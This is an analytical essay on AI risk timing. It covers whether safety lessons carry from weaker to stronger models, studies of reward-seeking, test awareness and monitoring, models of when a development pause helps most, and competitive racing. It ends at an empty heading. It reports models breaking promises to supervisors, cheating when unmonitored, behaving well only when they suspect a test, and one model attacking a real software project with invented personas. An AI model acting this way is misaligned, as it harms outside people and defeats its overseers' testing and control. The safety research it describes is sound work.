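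The lack of a clear rise in harm is the best reason to doubt that attackers have gained a large advantage. Martin notes that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. AI has clearly made attack preparation faster, but the evidence that it has made attacks more damaging overall is still weak.

The backlog could still matter more later. Microsoft says models anyone can download trail closed ones by seven months at orchestrating attacks, about as long as Project Glasswing had run when Garrity made his count. If flaws go unrepaired for years while AI advances quickly, a much stronger misaligned system could use them to escape or spread. Anthropic expects software to become much safer in the long run because developers will catch flaws before release. On that view, the danger from hacking peaks after AI learns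 to find flaws and before people finish repairing them. Whether superintelligence arrives during that period depends on the pace of AI research.

### Whether anyone can change the order

AI companies automate what pays, and a small group of donors or officials can't redirect the whole industry. They might also waste their money, since a company would soon have built the same tool or a better model could later do the job at almost no cost. Forethought replies that markets may take a year or two to catch up, and that a temporary lead is enough if it comes at a critical time. It recommends choosing tools that markets neglect. Open-source security is one example, since businesses quickly fixed their own code while flaws in shared code remained until volunteers could fix them.

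A protective tool may also advance AI in general. Forethought thinks this is a minor concern for tools such as automated negotiation, which contribute little to core AI research. They could speed up AI by attracting investment or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other projects. Tools that automate research could have a larger effect, and Forethought accepts that this should count against them. Forethought's reply to the concern is weakest for cybersecurity, where the same model can defend or attack. Anthropic responded by limiting who could use Mythos Preview, but such limits help only until other developers have similar models.

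The hardest objection is that people may not use protective tools in time. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption takes years applies to these tools too, while an attacker can use a new model at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building, testing and introducing decision-making tools now, so that they are in wide use before an intelligence explosion. It also proposes removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI. Chismon suggests that organisations start with low-risk uses, such as summarising intelligence about threats, and judge further automation partly by how easily they could reverse a mistake.

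The rapid spread of AI in cybersecurity suggests that organisations will adopt a protective tool when it helps with a job they already do. Adoption is harder for AI that verifies an international agreement, because one government gains little by adopting the system alone, and its rival has to be confident that the system neither leaks secrets nor misses cheating. The two governments would need to test it together early enough to fix any problems they found.

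## Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones

Patched software and DNA screening keep some of their value whichever AI system comes next. Safety research may not, because a method that aligns or tests one model can fail on a more capable one. The transfer of safety knowledge is the extent to which research on weaker systems makes stronger ones less hazardous. If this transfer is high, developers can learn from early failures that do little harm, which lowers the later peak in risk. Otherwise, they could spend years correcting weak models and still be almost unprepared for the first truly dangerous one.

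### The first-try argument

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case that lessons from weaker systems carry over poorly to stronger ones. Engineers usually learn from failure. When a rocket explodes, they find out why and build a better one. AI developers can work this way only while their systems are too weak to take over. Once a system can take over, a serious failure may leave nobody able to try again, so methods tested only on weaker systems must work the first time.

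Even if failure would be irreversible, a method with a long record of success would probably succeed again if strong systems behaved like weak ones. The argument therefore also depends on something important changing when AI becomes able to take over. One such change is that the system gains a real opportunity to do so. A weak system never has that opportunity, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do with one. Developers can stage a false opportunity, but a system clever enough to seize a real one may also recognise the fake.

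In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only once AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They point out that developers have yet to solve far easier problems. Users can still trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and the models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts.

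Failures may carry over to stronger systems better than successes do, so these failures may be useful evidence even though the first-try argument holds that weak systems reveal little about strong ones. A developer who can't stop a weak model from lying has little reason to expect success with a strong one, whereas success with a weak model may be due to its weakness. Failures that come from incompetence, such as misunderstanding an instruction, are an exception, since they should become rarer as models improve.

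On this view, risk peaks at the first system able to take over. How capable that system must be depends partly on people's defences, so better security would let developers practise on stronger systems before they first try to align one that could take over. Success would not end the danger, because developers would also have to get the next generation right, though an aligned predecessor might help.

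### Learning from each generation

Amodei's case for pacing assumes that what researchers learn from current models will apply to stronger ones. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, and compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in interesting ways, and he calls them a "gold mine of insight". He believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels, and used it for alignment research, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

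The bacteria comparison also shows how this plan could fail. If researchers could learn little about the models of 2026 by studying those of 2023, they might learn little about superintelligence by studying today's models. Amodei's argument works if the gap between today's models and superintelligence is smaller than the gap between the 2023 and 2026 models, or if the relevant kinds of misbehaviour have now appeared and will only grow.

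Lessons from weaker systems would carry over more easily if each model were only slightly more capable than the last. Developers would then need to adapt a safety method only a little each time, and could repair it whenever it started to fail. A fast intelligence explosion would leave less time for safety research, and the much larger gaps between models would make the results of that research less reliable.

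### A shift as AI passes human ability

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), takes a middle position. He told Tom Reed of the *80,000 Hours Podcast* in June 2026 that the AI companies' plans could work. The companies train models to have good character, use models to help supervise models, and monitor the results closely. But he expects a "phase shift" as AI passes human ability, and all the evidence so far comes from before that shift. Nobody knows whether models will then change for the better or the worse.

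Irving and Amodei have disagreed about this since they worked together at OpenAI. Around 2018 or 2019, Amodei's view was that if a model was trained on plenty of good behaviour and then made larger, the good behaviour would extend to new situations. Irving's doubts come partly from experience with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. Its developers had trained it fairly well to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but when they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

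That failure came from a change of subject, without a large increase in ability, and the developers could see and correct it. It shows that training can teach a narrower lesson than intended, which is a weaker claim than that of a phase shift. Irving accepts that better models generalise better, but thinks companies rely on this too much. He adds that a failed capability experiment produces a weak model, so developers notice and try again, while a bad enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

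Theory might carry over to stronger systems better than experience with weaker ones does, because a proof holds for a system of any strength as long as its assumptions still describe that system. Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving cofounded, plans to use mathematics and small experiments to reproduce problems that arise only when AI surpasses its supervisors. Even a negative result would be useful if it showed that a popular method must eventually fail.

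The next generation of AI might also work differently from today's language models. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, says in an interview with Shapira (*How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*) that he expects a shift to more "brain-like" AI that won't be as friendly as current models seem. Findings about how language models respond to training could then become obsolete, even if the new systems were no more capable.

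### Why training spreads some traits

If researchers could predict how a model's behaviour will change during training, they would have less need to learn each lesson from an accident. Several studies from late 2026 treat the problem as a form of evolution. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait *z* changes in each round by

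Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄,

where *w* is success and w̄ is average success. A trait therefore spreads if it tends to occur in successful attempts, even if the grader never looks at it.

Suppose half of a model's answers sound overconfident, and these succeed 60 percent of the time while the rest succeed 40 percent. If each round weights the two kinds of answer by their success rates, the overconfident share rises to 60 percent after one round and about 88 percent after five. *Trait Hitchhiking* found the same pattern in a small simulation. With the reward function unchanged, traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and less common if they correlated negatively.

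The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested this kind of prediction on a larger scale. Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers measured how common each behaviour was and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. They put these measurements into a formula, with one constant fitted to a single training run, to predict how much each component of the reward would improve. Across 318 runs, the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The early measurements also predicted whether training would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour under different reward functions.

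This is good evidence that some knowledge carries over from an early version of a model to a later one. But the prediction relies on a behaviour's advantage staying roughly constant. Suppose honest answers succeed half the time and a weak model's lies succeed 30 percent of the time. Each round of training then cuts the odds of lying by 40 percent. If a stronger model's lies succeed 70 percent of the time, the same training raises those odds by 40 percent per round. Lying would seem to be disappearing until the model became good at it. Researchers could catch the reversal by measuring the advantage again, but only if they could still recognise the lies.

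*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training could favour working out what the grader rewards, which helps with nearly every task, over habits that help with only one. In the toy model, this strategy can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough. Companies want varied training because it makes AI models more capable, so the danger might grow along with capability.

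### Reward-seeking during one training run

There is now some evidence of this tendency in a real model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied "reward-seeking", which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like an aligned one. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed.

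Researchers trained two copies of a model on large collections of invented documents. In one collection, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the model cared only about its developers' wishes, the first copy would break the promise less often than the second. If it sought reward, the first copy would break the promise more often, because it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task.

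The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promises at close to the higher rate even before it had read any invented documents. The trend also appeared in trivial choices of programming style across 14 coding tests, where later versions sided more with the grader against users or the company. When the documents set users against the company's leadership, the results changed little over the run, so the late version had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The team also tried the method on three models it had trained to please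 graders, users or the leadership, and the method correctly identified which group each model was trained to please.

On a pessimistic reading, the late version's honesty depended on what it predicted would be rewarded, so it might not be honest when its work wasn't graded. But the researchers found the fault while it was harmless and could track it as it grew, which supports a more optimistic reading, since learning by iteration should work this way. The run also left out the safety training that released models receive, and the tests covered only coding.

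Repeating the measurement on each new generation of released models would help decide between these readings. If sensitivity to the grader stayed low as the models became more capable, safety training would be transferring, whereas if it rose again, the training would be becoming less effective. The measurement may also become less reliable, however. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes recognised the conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user for that reason.

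### Replaying attacks on real targets

Failures outside the laboratory give researchers another way to compare generations of models. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of AI hacking abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to retrieve information from a simulated network. It then submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the attack failed.

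The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes the results of AISI's replays of the incident, published in October. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often agreed, when asked, that attacking would do harm. When it misjudged whether the target was real, it always mistook a real target for a simulated one.

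Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays but said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic ran its own replay from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

Anthropic had found a similar pattern in September, when it investigated four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests by another partner. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

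These results allow at least three readings:

- Anthropic's training improved. The company found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced self-serving reasoning on a test it had kept out of training.
- The newer models are better at spotting tests and behave well when they spot one. The lower figures would then understate how often they would attack in the real world.
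- The newer models attack mainly when they correctly judge that nobody can get hurt, so the figures would overstate the danger.

Researchers can't decide between them by taking a model's statements at face value. Mythos 5 also said repeatedly that it was in a simulation when it wasn't. Separate copies, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Researchers would need to see how the newer models act when they firmly believe the target is real, and to confirm that belief by some means other than asking them.

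Newer models have not improved at every company, either. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. Lessons can evidently carry over between generations at one company while a newer model at another behaves worse.

Most worrying for the first-try argument, Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, because the company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, and it could learn by iteration in this way because the failure was survivable. A monitor designed to catch sabotage by reading models' reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, since the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated, but other monitors would have caught it.

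### When passing a test means little

Standard alignment tests also failed to distinguish production models from Hacker-Opus, which Anthropic had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Pistillo and colleagues cite this as evidence that companies may hand research over to a misaligned agent without knowing it.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model is misaligned, and that aligned models always pass its test. If misaligned models pass a quarter of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 6 percent. If they pass nine times out of ten, a pass lowers it only to about 18 percent. A test can lose nearly all its value from one generation of models to the next, even if every model still passes.

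Hacker-Opus could be unrepresentative, since people planted its faults on purpose, and natural faults may be easier to find. But nobody planted the recklessness in Mythos 5, and the tests before its release missed that too. A better check would be blind trials in which one team plants many kinds of faults in models of increasing strength and another tries to pick out the faulty models. If the second team's success rate fell as the models improved, the tests would not be carrying over to stronger systems.

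AISI has been trying to make its tests harder for models to recognise. By November 2025, it had improved its testing software enough that models could no longer reliably tell ordinary tasks run in it from real use. When asked, though, they could still use the content of the tasks to tell alignment tests from ordinary use. In April 2026, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

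*Propensities Please* (2026) offers a way to test whether models behave well only because they suspect they are being watched. Researchers told models to get the highest possible score on coding tasks where honest work would not earn full marks, which gave the models a known motive to cheat. Training on invented documents then made the models more likely to believe what they read about whether they were being monitored. In one task without monitoring, this training raised cheating from 39 percent of attempts to 100 percent. In another task, the model never cheated in 100 monitored attempts, before or after the training. Suspicion of monitoring had therefore been preventing much of the cheating. Applying the same method to the newer Claude models could show whether their improvement persists when they no longer suspect a test.

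Researchers could also measure transfer directly by finalizing a safety method before a stronger model exists, then applying it to that model unchanged. Results so far are mixed. The methods from Chen and colleagues' experiment kept working on larger models, but the one Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 made almost no difference.

Neither experiment goes beyond human ability, where Irving expects the shift. But AI will not surpass people at everything at once. In fields where it may surpass them early, such as mathematics or hacking, researchers can test whether their methods still work when the model knows more than its supervisors. If the methods fail, developers will have a warning before AI is superhuman in general. If they work, the first-try argument is somewhat weaker, although no experiment can safely give a model a real chance to take over.

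## When added safety work prevents the most harm

The most dangerous stage of AI development is not necessarily the best time for extra safety research. Early research makes every later system safer, as long as its lessons still apply. Later research may be more productive because better AI can help and researchers can study the systems they are worried about. But by then, people have already been exposed to some of the risk.

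Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares these effects within the takeoff period. Under its main assumptions, a year's pause for safety research does the most good at the very start. Bostrom would rather move quickly to advanced AI and pause once it exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress can lower total risk. These writers disagree largely because they count different losses from waiting.

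### Gan's model of the takeoff period

Gan measures capability, F, on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. The hazard in a given month is

[h(F) + k(F) · F′] · e^(−S).

As before, h(F) is the monthly state hazard and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability. Multiplying k(F) by F′, the capability gained per month, gives the monthly step hazard. S is safety knowledge, and e^(−S) is the fraction of each hazard that remains once developers apply it. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards at the current capability level and every later one.

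Gan's 18-month scenario has a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. Even with ordinary safety research under way, the hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month. A full month at that final rate would carry a risk of about 70 percent.

Nobody has measured any of these inputs to the model. The 18 months and the 75 percent are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan assumes that the danger is concentrated late, so that a given gain in capability is nine times as dangerous at the end of the range as at the beginning.

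The productivity of safety research is also a guess. The AI Futures Project thinks that government limits on each company's risk could lower the total risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as equivalent to the effect of a year's pause at the start, then works backwards to calculate that each month of ordinary safety research reduces the hazard by 8.3 percent. The scenario therefore assumes that a year's pause at the start greatly reduces risk.

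Many people would assume a lower starting risk. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 put the risk of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk reduces every hazard by the same proportion, which changes how much a pause helps but not the best time to begin it.

Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both a monthly limit on risk and a delay of no more than a year. No policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, but at least one policy can if safety research is more than 69 percent as productive. Those thresholds are the same at starting risks of 75, 25, 10 and 5 percent, as long as the regulator tightens the monthly limit to match.

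### What a month of waiting is worth

Suppose a company stops advancing capability for a month and does safety research instead. If the research adds a small amount m to safety knowledge, it removes about that fraction of the hazard still ahead, A, and so saves mA. In the meantime people live with the systems they already have, whose hazard is w = h(F) · e^(−S). The month lowers the total hazard by

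mA − w.

During the pause, the company shifts the half of its computing power that it normally uses for capability research to safety research, while customers keep their share. Because of diminishing returns, safety research becomes only 2.2 times as fast, so m is 0.19. The table shows the formula's results for the first month of a pause at four points in the scenario.

| Start of the pause | Capability range already covered | Hazard still ahead (A) | Removed by a month's research (mA) | Added by waiting (w) | Net saving |
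|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | None | 1.39 | 0.26 | Under 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Month 11.0 | A quarter | 1.26 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Month 15.1 | Half | 1.04 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Month 17.0 | Three quarters | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.06 |

Although most of the danger comes late, a month of preparation prevents the most harm at the beginning, when all of the hazard is still ahead and existing systems add very little to it. After month 16.7, even the first month of a pause does more harm than good, because the systems in use are by then very dangerous and too little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

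Later months of a pause are worth less than the first, because by then research has already removed part of the hazard. Twelve months together are worth about 4.8 times as much as the first month. A 12-month pause at month 0 therefore cuts the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.16, and the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. By the same calculation, a starting risk of 25 percent would fall to about 3 percent, and 5 percent would fall to about 0.6 percent.

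These results assume that after the pause, the company follows its original development path exactly a year late. That takes restraint because computing power has quadrupled during the pause, so the company must use only an eighth of it, instead of half, to keep to the original pace. Gan also models a pause from month 1.5 after which the company goes back to using half of the computing power. The company then moves through the later levels faster than it would have without the pause, and the risk is 20 percent.

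### When a later pause is better

Gan tests two reasons to delay safety work. Safety research may become more productive as AI improves, and knowledge from early systems may become less useful as later systems grow less like them.

| Productivity of safety research at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk after an immediate pause | Risk after the best-timed pause |
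|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Higher research productivity alone doesn't justify delaying the pause. If early knowledge keeps its full value, a year of intensive research at the start removes 89 percent of all later hazard, so more productive research could remove little more. If half of that knowledge loses its value, more hazard remains. By month 9.2, research is about 22 percent more productive, and its results lose less value because less capability growth remains. A pause starting then therefore gives later systems 39 percent more safety knowledge than one starting immediately.

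Pausing on the best date is still only three percentage points better than pausing immediately, whereas pausing at all saves at least 44 points. In this model, choosing a slightly wrong month matters far less than not pausing or waiting until the final weeks.

The best time to start the pause is fairly early when measured by capability rather than time. The best start is month 9.2, when AI has covered only about 18 percent of the capability range. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months and the other assumptions stay the same, the best start moves to month 26, when AI has covered about 26 percent.

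A limit on monthly risk can push the pause later. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table, if a regulator caps the hazard at 0.15 a month, the pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, too much of the knowledge fades to keep the final systems under the cap. If it starts later, the company has already broken the cap. The delay raises the total risk from about 27 percent to about 32. Under the much stricter cap that Gan mainly uses, 0.0492 a month, no 12-month pause of this kind is enough.

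Added safety work also means that customers get less computing power or wait longer for better models. Under one very cautious policy, the company spends a year using all its computing power for safety, then follows its original development path while giving safety research all the computing power left over. The risk falls to 2 percent, but customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have had over five years. A milder version begins with seven and a half months of safety research. It reduces customers' value by 4.1 percent and leaves a risk of 8 percent.

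### Bostrom's case for pausing once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply when researchers have the actual system they are worried about. Until then they can study only its weaker predecessors and develop methods that might carry over. Afterwards they can probe the real system under controlled conditions, raise its abilities slowly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting gains a "safety windfall" and expects them to shrink in stages:

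- very rapid progress for weeks or months;
- fast progress for about a year, with the easiest problems out of the way;
- several years at roughly the pace that researchers managed before the system existed;
- very slow progress after that, mostly through fundamental research.

If so, the months just after the system appears add more to safety than the months before or the years after. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years. In some, it is also worth speeding up the earlier work to reach this productive stage sooner. The lengths of the stages and the rates of progress are assumptions, like Gan's.

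In another version, the length of the pause depends on test results. Nobody knows the system's initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, developers run a test, and the chance that the system fails equals its remaining risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40 percent. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. But this assumes that a very dangerous system will usually fail. The tests would be much less informative if the system recognised them and behaved well for that reason, as some current models may do.

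### Whose interests count

Bostrom's pauses are short because he takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent.

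People can also wait for the risk to fall. In Bostrom's simplest model of waiting, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) · ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after superintelligence are m₀ and m₁, or 1/40 and 1/1,400. The best delay is zero if the formula gives a negative number.

If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety work cuts it by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If the risk halves every year, the best delay is only 3.9 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, waiting isn't worthwhile, because too many people would die before the risk fell much. Bostrom then accounts for a preference for earlier benefits, a better quality of life after superintelligence, and a reluctance to gamble with one's life. These change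 the best delay but rarely make it very long.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations, whose importance was central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom acknowledges that he has set them aside for a later paper and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks these caveats let Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while still spreading it.

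Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he offers no survey. He also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

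The best delay depends heavily on the premise. Suppose the aim is humanity's long-term survival, and waiting carries only a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction from other causes (an invented figure). If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 38.

Even so, the person-affecting view is compatible with Gan's pause. A year of waiting would lead to the deaths of about 2.5 percent of people. In Gan's scenario, it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, or by more than four points if the starting risk is only 5 percent. By Bostrom's simplest measure, the pause would be worthwhile in both cases.

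### When faster progress lowers total risk

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, faster progress lowers total risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. Permanent stagnation makes an eventual catastrophe certain, because the hazard stays constant and above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 state. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

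In the extended model, society chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. As growth makes people richer, giving up consumption reduces their well-being less, and they have more to lose. The hazard can then rise at first and fall later, even if each new technology is dangerous in itself. Merely expecting faster growth can also make people more careful today, because a better future is worth more protection.

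The result is different in Gan's model because safety knowledge builds up month by month. If capability moves faster, researchers have learned less by the time it reaches each level. The same is true in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own counterexample, where safety improves on a fixed schedule. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k while better policies and tools divide the hazard by (1 + t)², the cumulative hazard is 1/(1 − k) for k below 1. It is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and infinite when k is 1 or more.

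Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the monthly step hazard grow with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ, to allow for the possibility that haste makes each step more dangerous. Gan's formula corresponds to ζ = 1.

Suppose instead that ζ is 2, and that state and step hazard are equal at full speed, as they are in Gan's scenario. Halving the speed would double the state hazard at each level and halve the step hazard, raising their sum by a quarter. Doubling the speed would also raise the sum by a quarter. If safety research achieved nothing, full speed would be the safest pace, so only what researchers learn in the extra time could justify slowing down.

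Gan finds similar results when safety research produces no knowledge. Slowing capability research steadily so that the takeoff period lasts a year longer raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A one-year pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, but only because the company resumes with more computing power and spends less time at the dangerous later levels. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. If ζ is above 1, racing to catch up could also cancel the benefit of the early pause.

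### Danger after the takeoff period

Gan's baseline includes no danger after the takeoff period, so a pause at the very end can't help, however productive the research is. In Bostrom's model, by contrast, the catastrophe happens at launch, so all of the AI risk is still ahead during the pause.

The two proposals might describe the same moment, since Bostrom deliberately leaves "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) undefined. If AGI means early human-level AI, Bostrom's pause comes at the start of Gan's takeoff period, which is the best time for added safety work in Gan's baseline. If AGI means AI that dominates top experts, the pause comes at the end of that period, when Gan's baseline assumes that added safety work has no benefit.

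If the pause comes at the end and danger continues afterwards, existing systems in Gan's scenario carry a state hazard of 0.60 a month at that point. With m at 0.19, the first month of the pause is worthwhile only if the hazard still ahead is above 3.2, equivalent to a 96 percent risk of catastrophe. That threshold would fall to a risk of about 28 percent if developers could contain the system well enough to cut its hazard to a tenth, and to about 10 percent if safety research were also three times as productive.

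A late pause therefore depends heavily on whether people can keep a very capable system without much danger. Bostrom finds that the best pause is only modestly shorter if the death rate doubles from 2.5 to 5 percent a year once such systems exist. But that increase is tiny compared with 0.60 a month.

Continuing danger also strengthens the case for the AI Futures Project's rule that companies may use only older models for AI research. This rule slows progress mainly at the later levels. Gan sets each rule to cause a year's delay. The older-models rule lowers the risk of catastrophe by 6.8 percentage points in the baseline, and by 29.8 if state hazard continues after takeoff. Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, which cause more of their delay early, lower it by 58.6 and 64.3 points. They also do better in the eight other versions of the model that Gan tries. But the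 timing of the delay only partly explains the difference, because the minimum shares also raise safety's portion of computing power from 5 to 25 percent, while the older-models rule doesn't.

Bostrom mentions a drawback of pausing early that Gan's model leaves out. If people pause too soon and conclude that it was pointless, they may be less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. Even if month 0 is the best time for a single pause, pausing then could make a second pause harder to obtain.

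## Whether developers can slow down when the danger is greatest

A well-timed pause helps only if a company is willing to take it. Several companies are competing to build the most capable AI, and each loses more by pausing late in the takeoff period than early. In Gan's scenario, a company that stops for an average month loses about 2 percent of the takeoff range in the first quarter and 25 percent in the last. Companies may therefore refuse to pause when the safety tax is highest.

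### Why companies race

Each company also bears only part of the risk it creates. If one company's AI causes a catastrophe, every company is harmed. A company that slows down therefore protects its rivals as well as itself, but it alone bears the loss of its lead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical companies competing for a commercial prize. The prize makes up half of the industry's value if there is no catastrophe, and a year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. If one company took a month longer over the takeoff period, the industry's cumulative hazard would fall by about 0.028, which would raise that company's expected earnings by about 2.8 percent. The delay would also cost the company about 2.8 percent of its expected earnings, nearly all because it would be less likely to win the prize. The company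 therefore gains nothing by slowing down.

If all three companies take the extra month, the hazard falls by 0.083 and nobody's chance of winning changes. The only cost is the 0.25 percent lost by receiving the money a month later, so the benefit of the delay is now 33 times its cost. If the companies all followed one rule for the share of computing power used for capability research, set to maximise their joint earnings, the takeoff period would lengthen from 18 months to 69.

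| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if three companies race | 75% | 25% |
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Benefit of a shared month's delay, as a multiple of its cost | 33 | 6.9 |
| Computing power for capability research under the common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |

These results come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. Gan chose the value of a head start so that racing companies would finish in exactly the assumed 18 months. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no such value exists, and many AI researchers put the risk lower than that. The common rule is also extreme, since a limit of 0.06 percent of computing power would almost halt capability research for years. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the risk falls only to 47 percent.

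Each company in the model chooses one share for the whole takeoff period, so the model can't show whether companies would race harder near the end. It does suggest that one company could reduce the risk substantially on its own. If one company adopts the common rule's share, its rivals cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction of 18 percentage points is only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves.

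In these calculations, more competition raises the risk, from 53 percent with two racing companies to 81 percent with four or five. Companies would slow to the common rule's pace if each published its capability findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

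### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team make sure its controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further checks. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

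Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from moving fast. Audits could lead companies to do more safety work, but the companies might respond to the lower risk by racing faster. If every company in the model had to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, each would put all the rest into capability research and leave nothing for customers. The risk would still fall from 75 to 54 percent. The model probably exaggerates this response, because it leaves out the money companies earn from customers during the race.

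### Delays companies have already accepted

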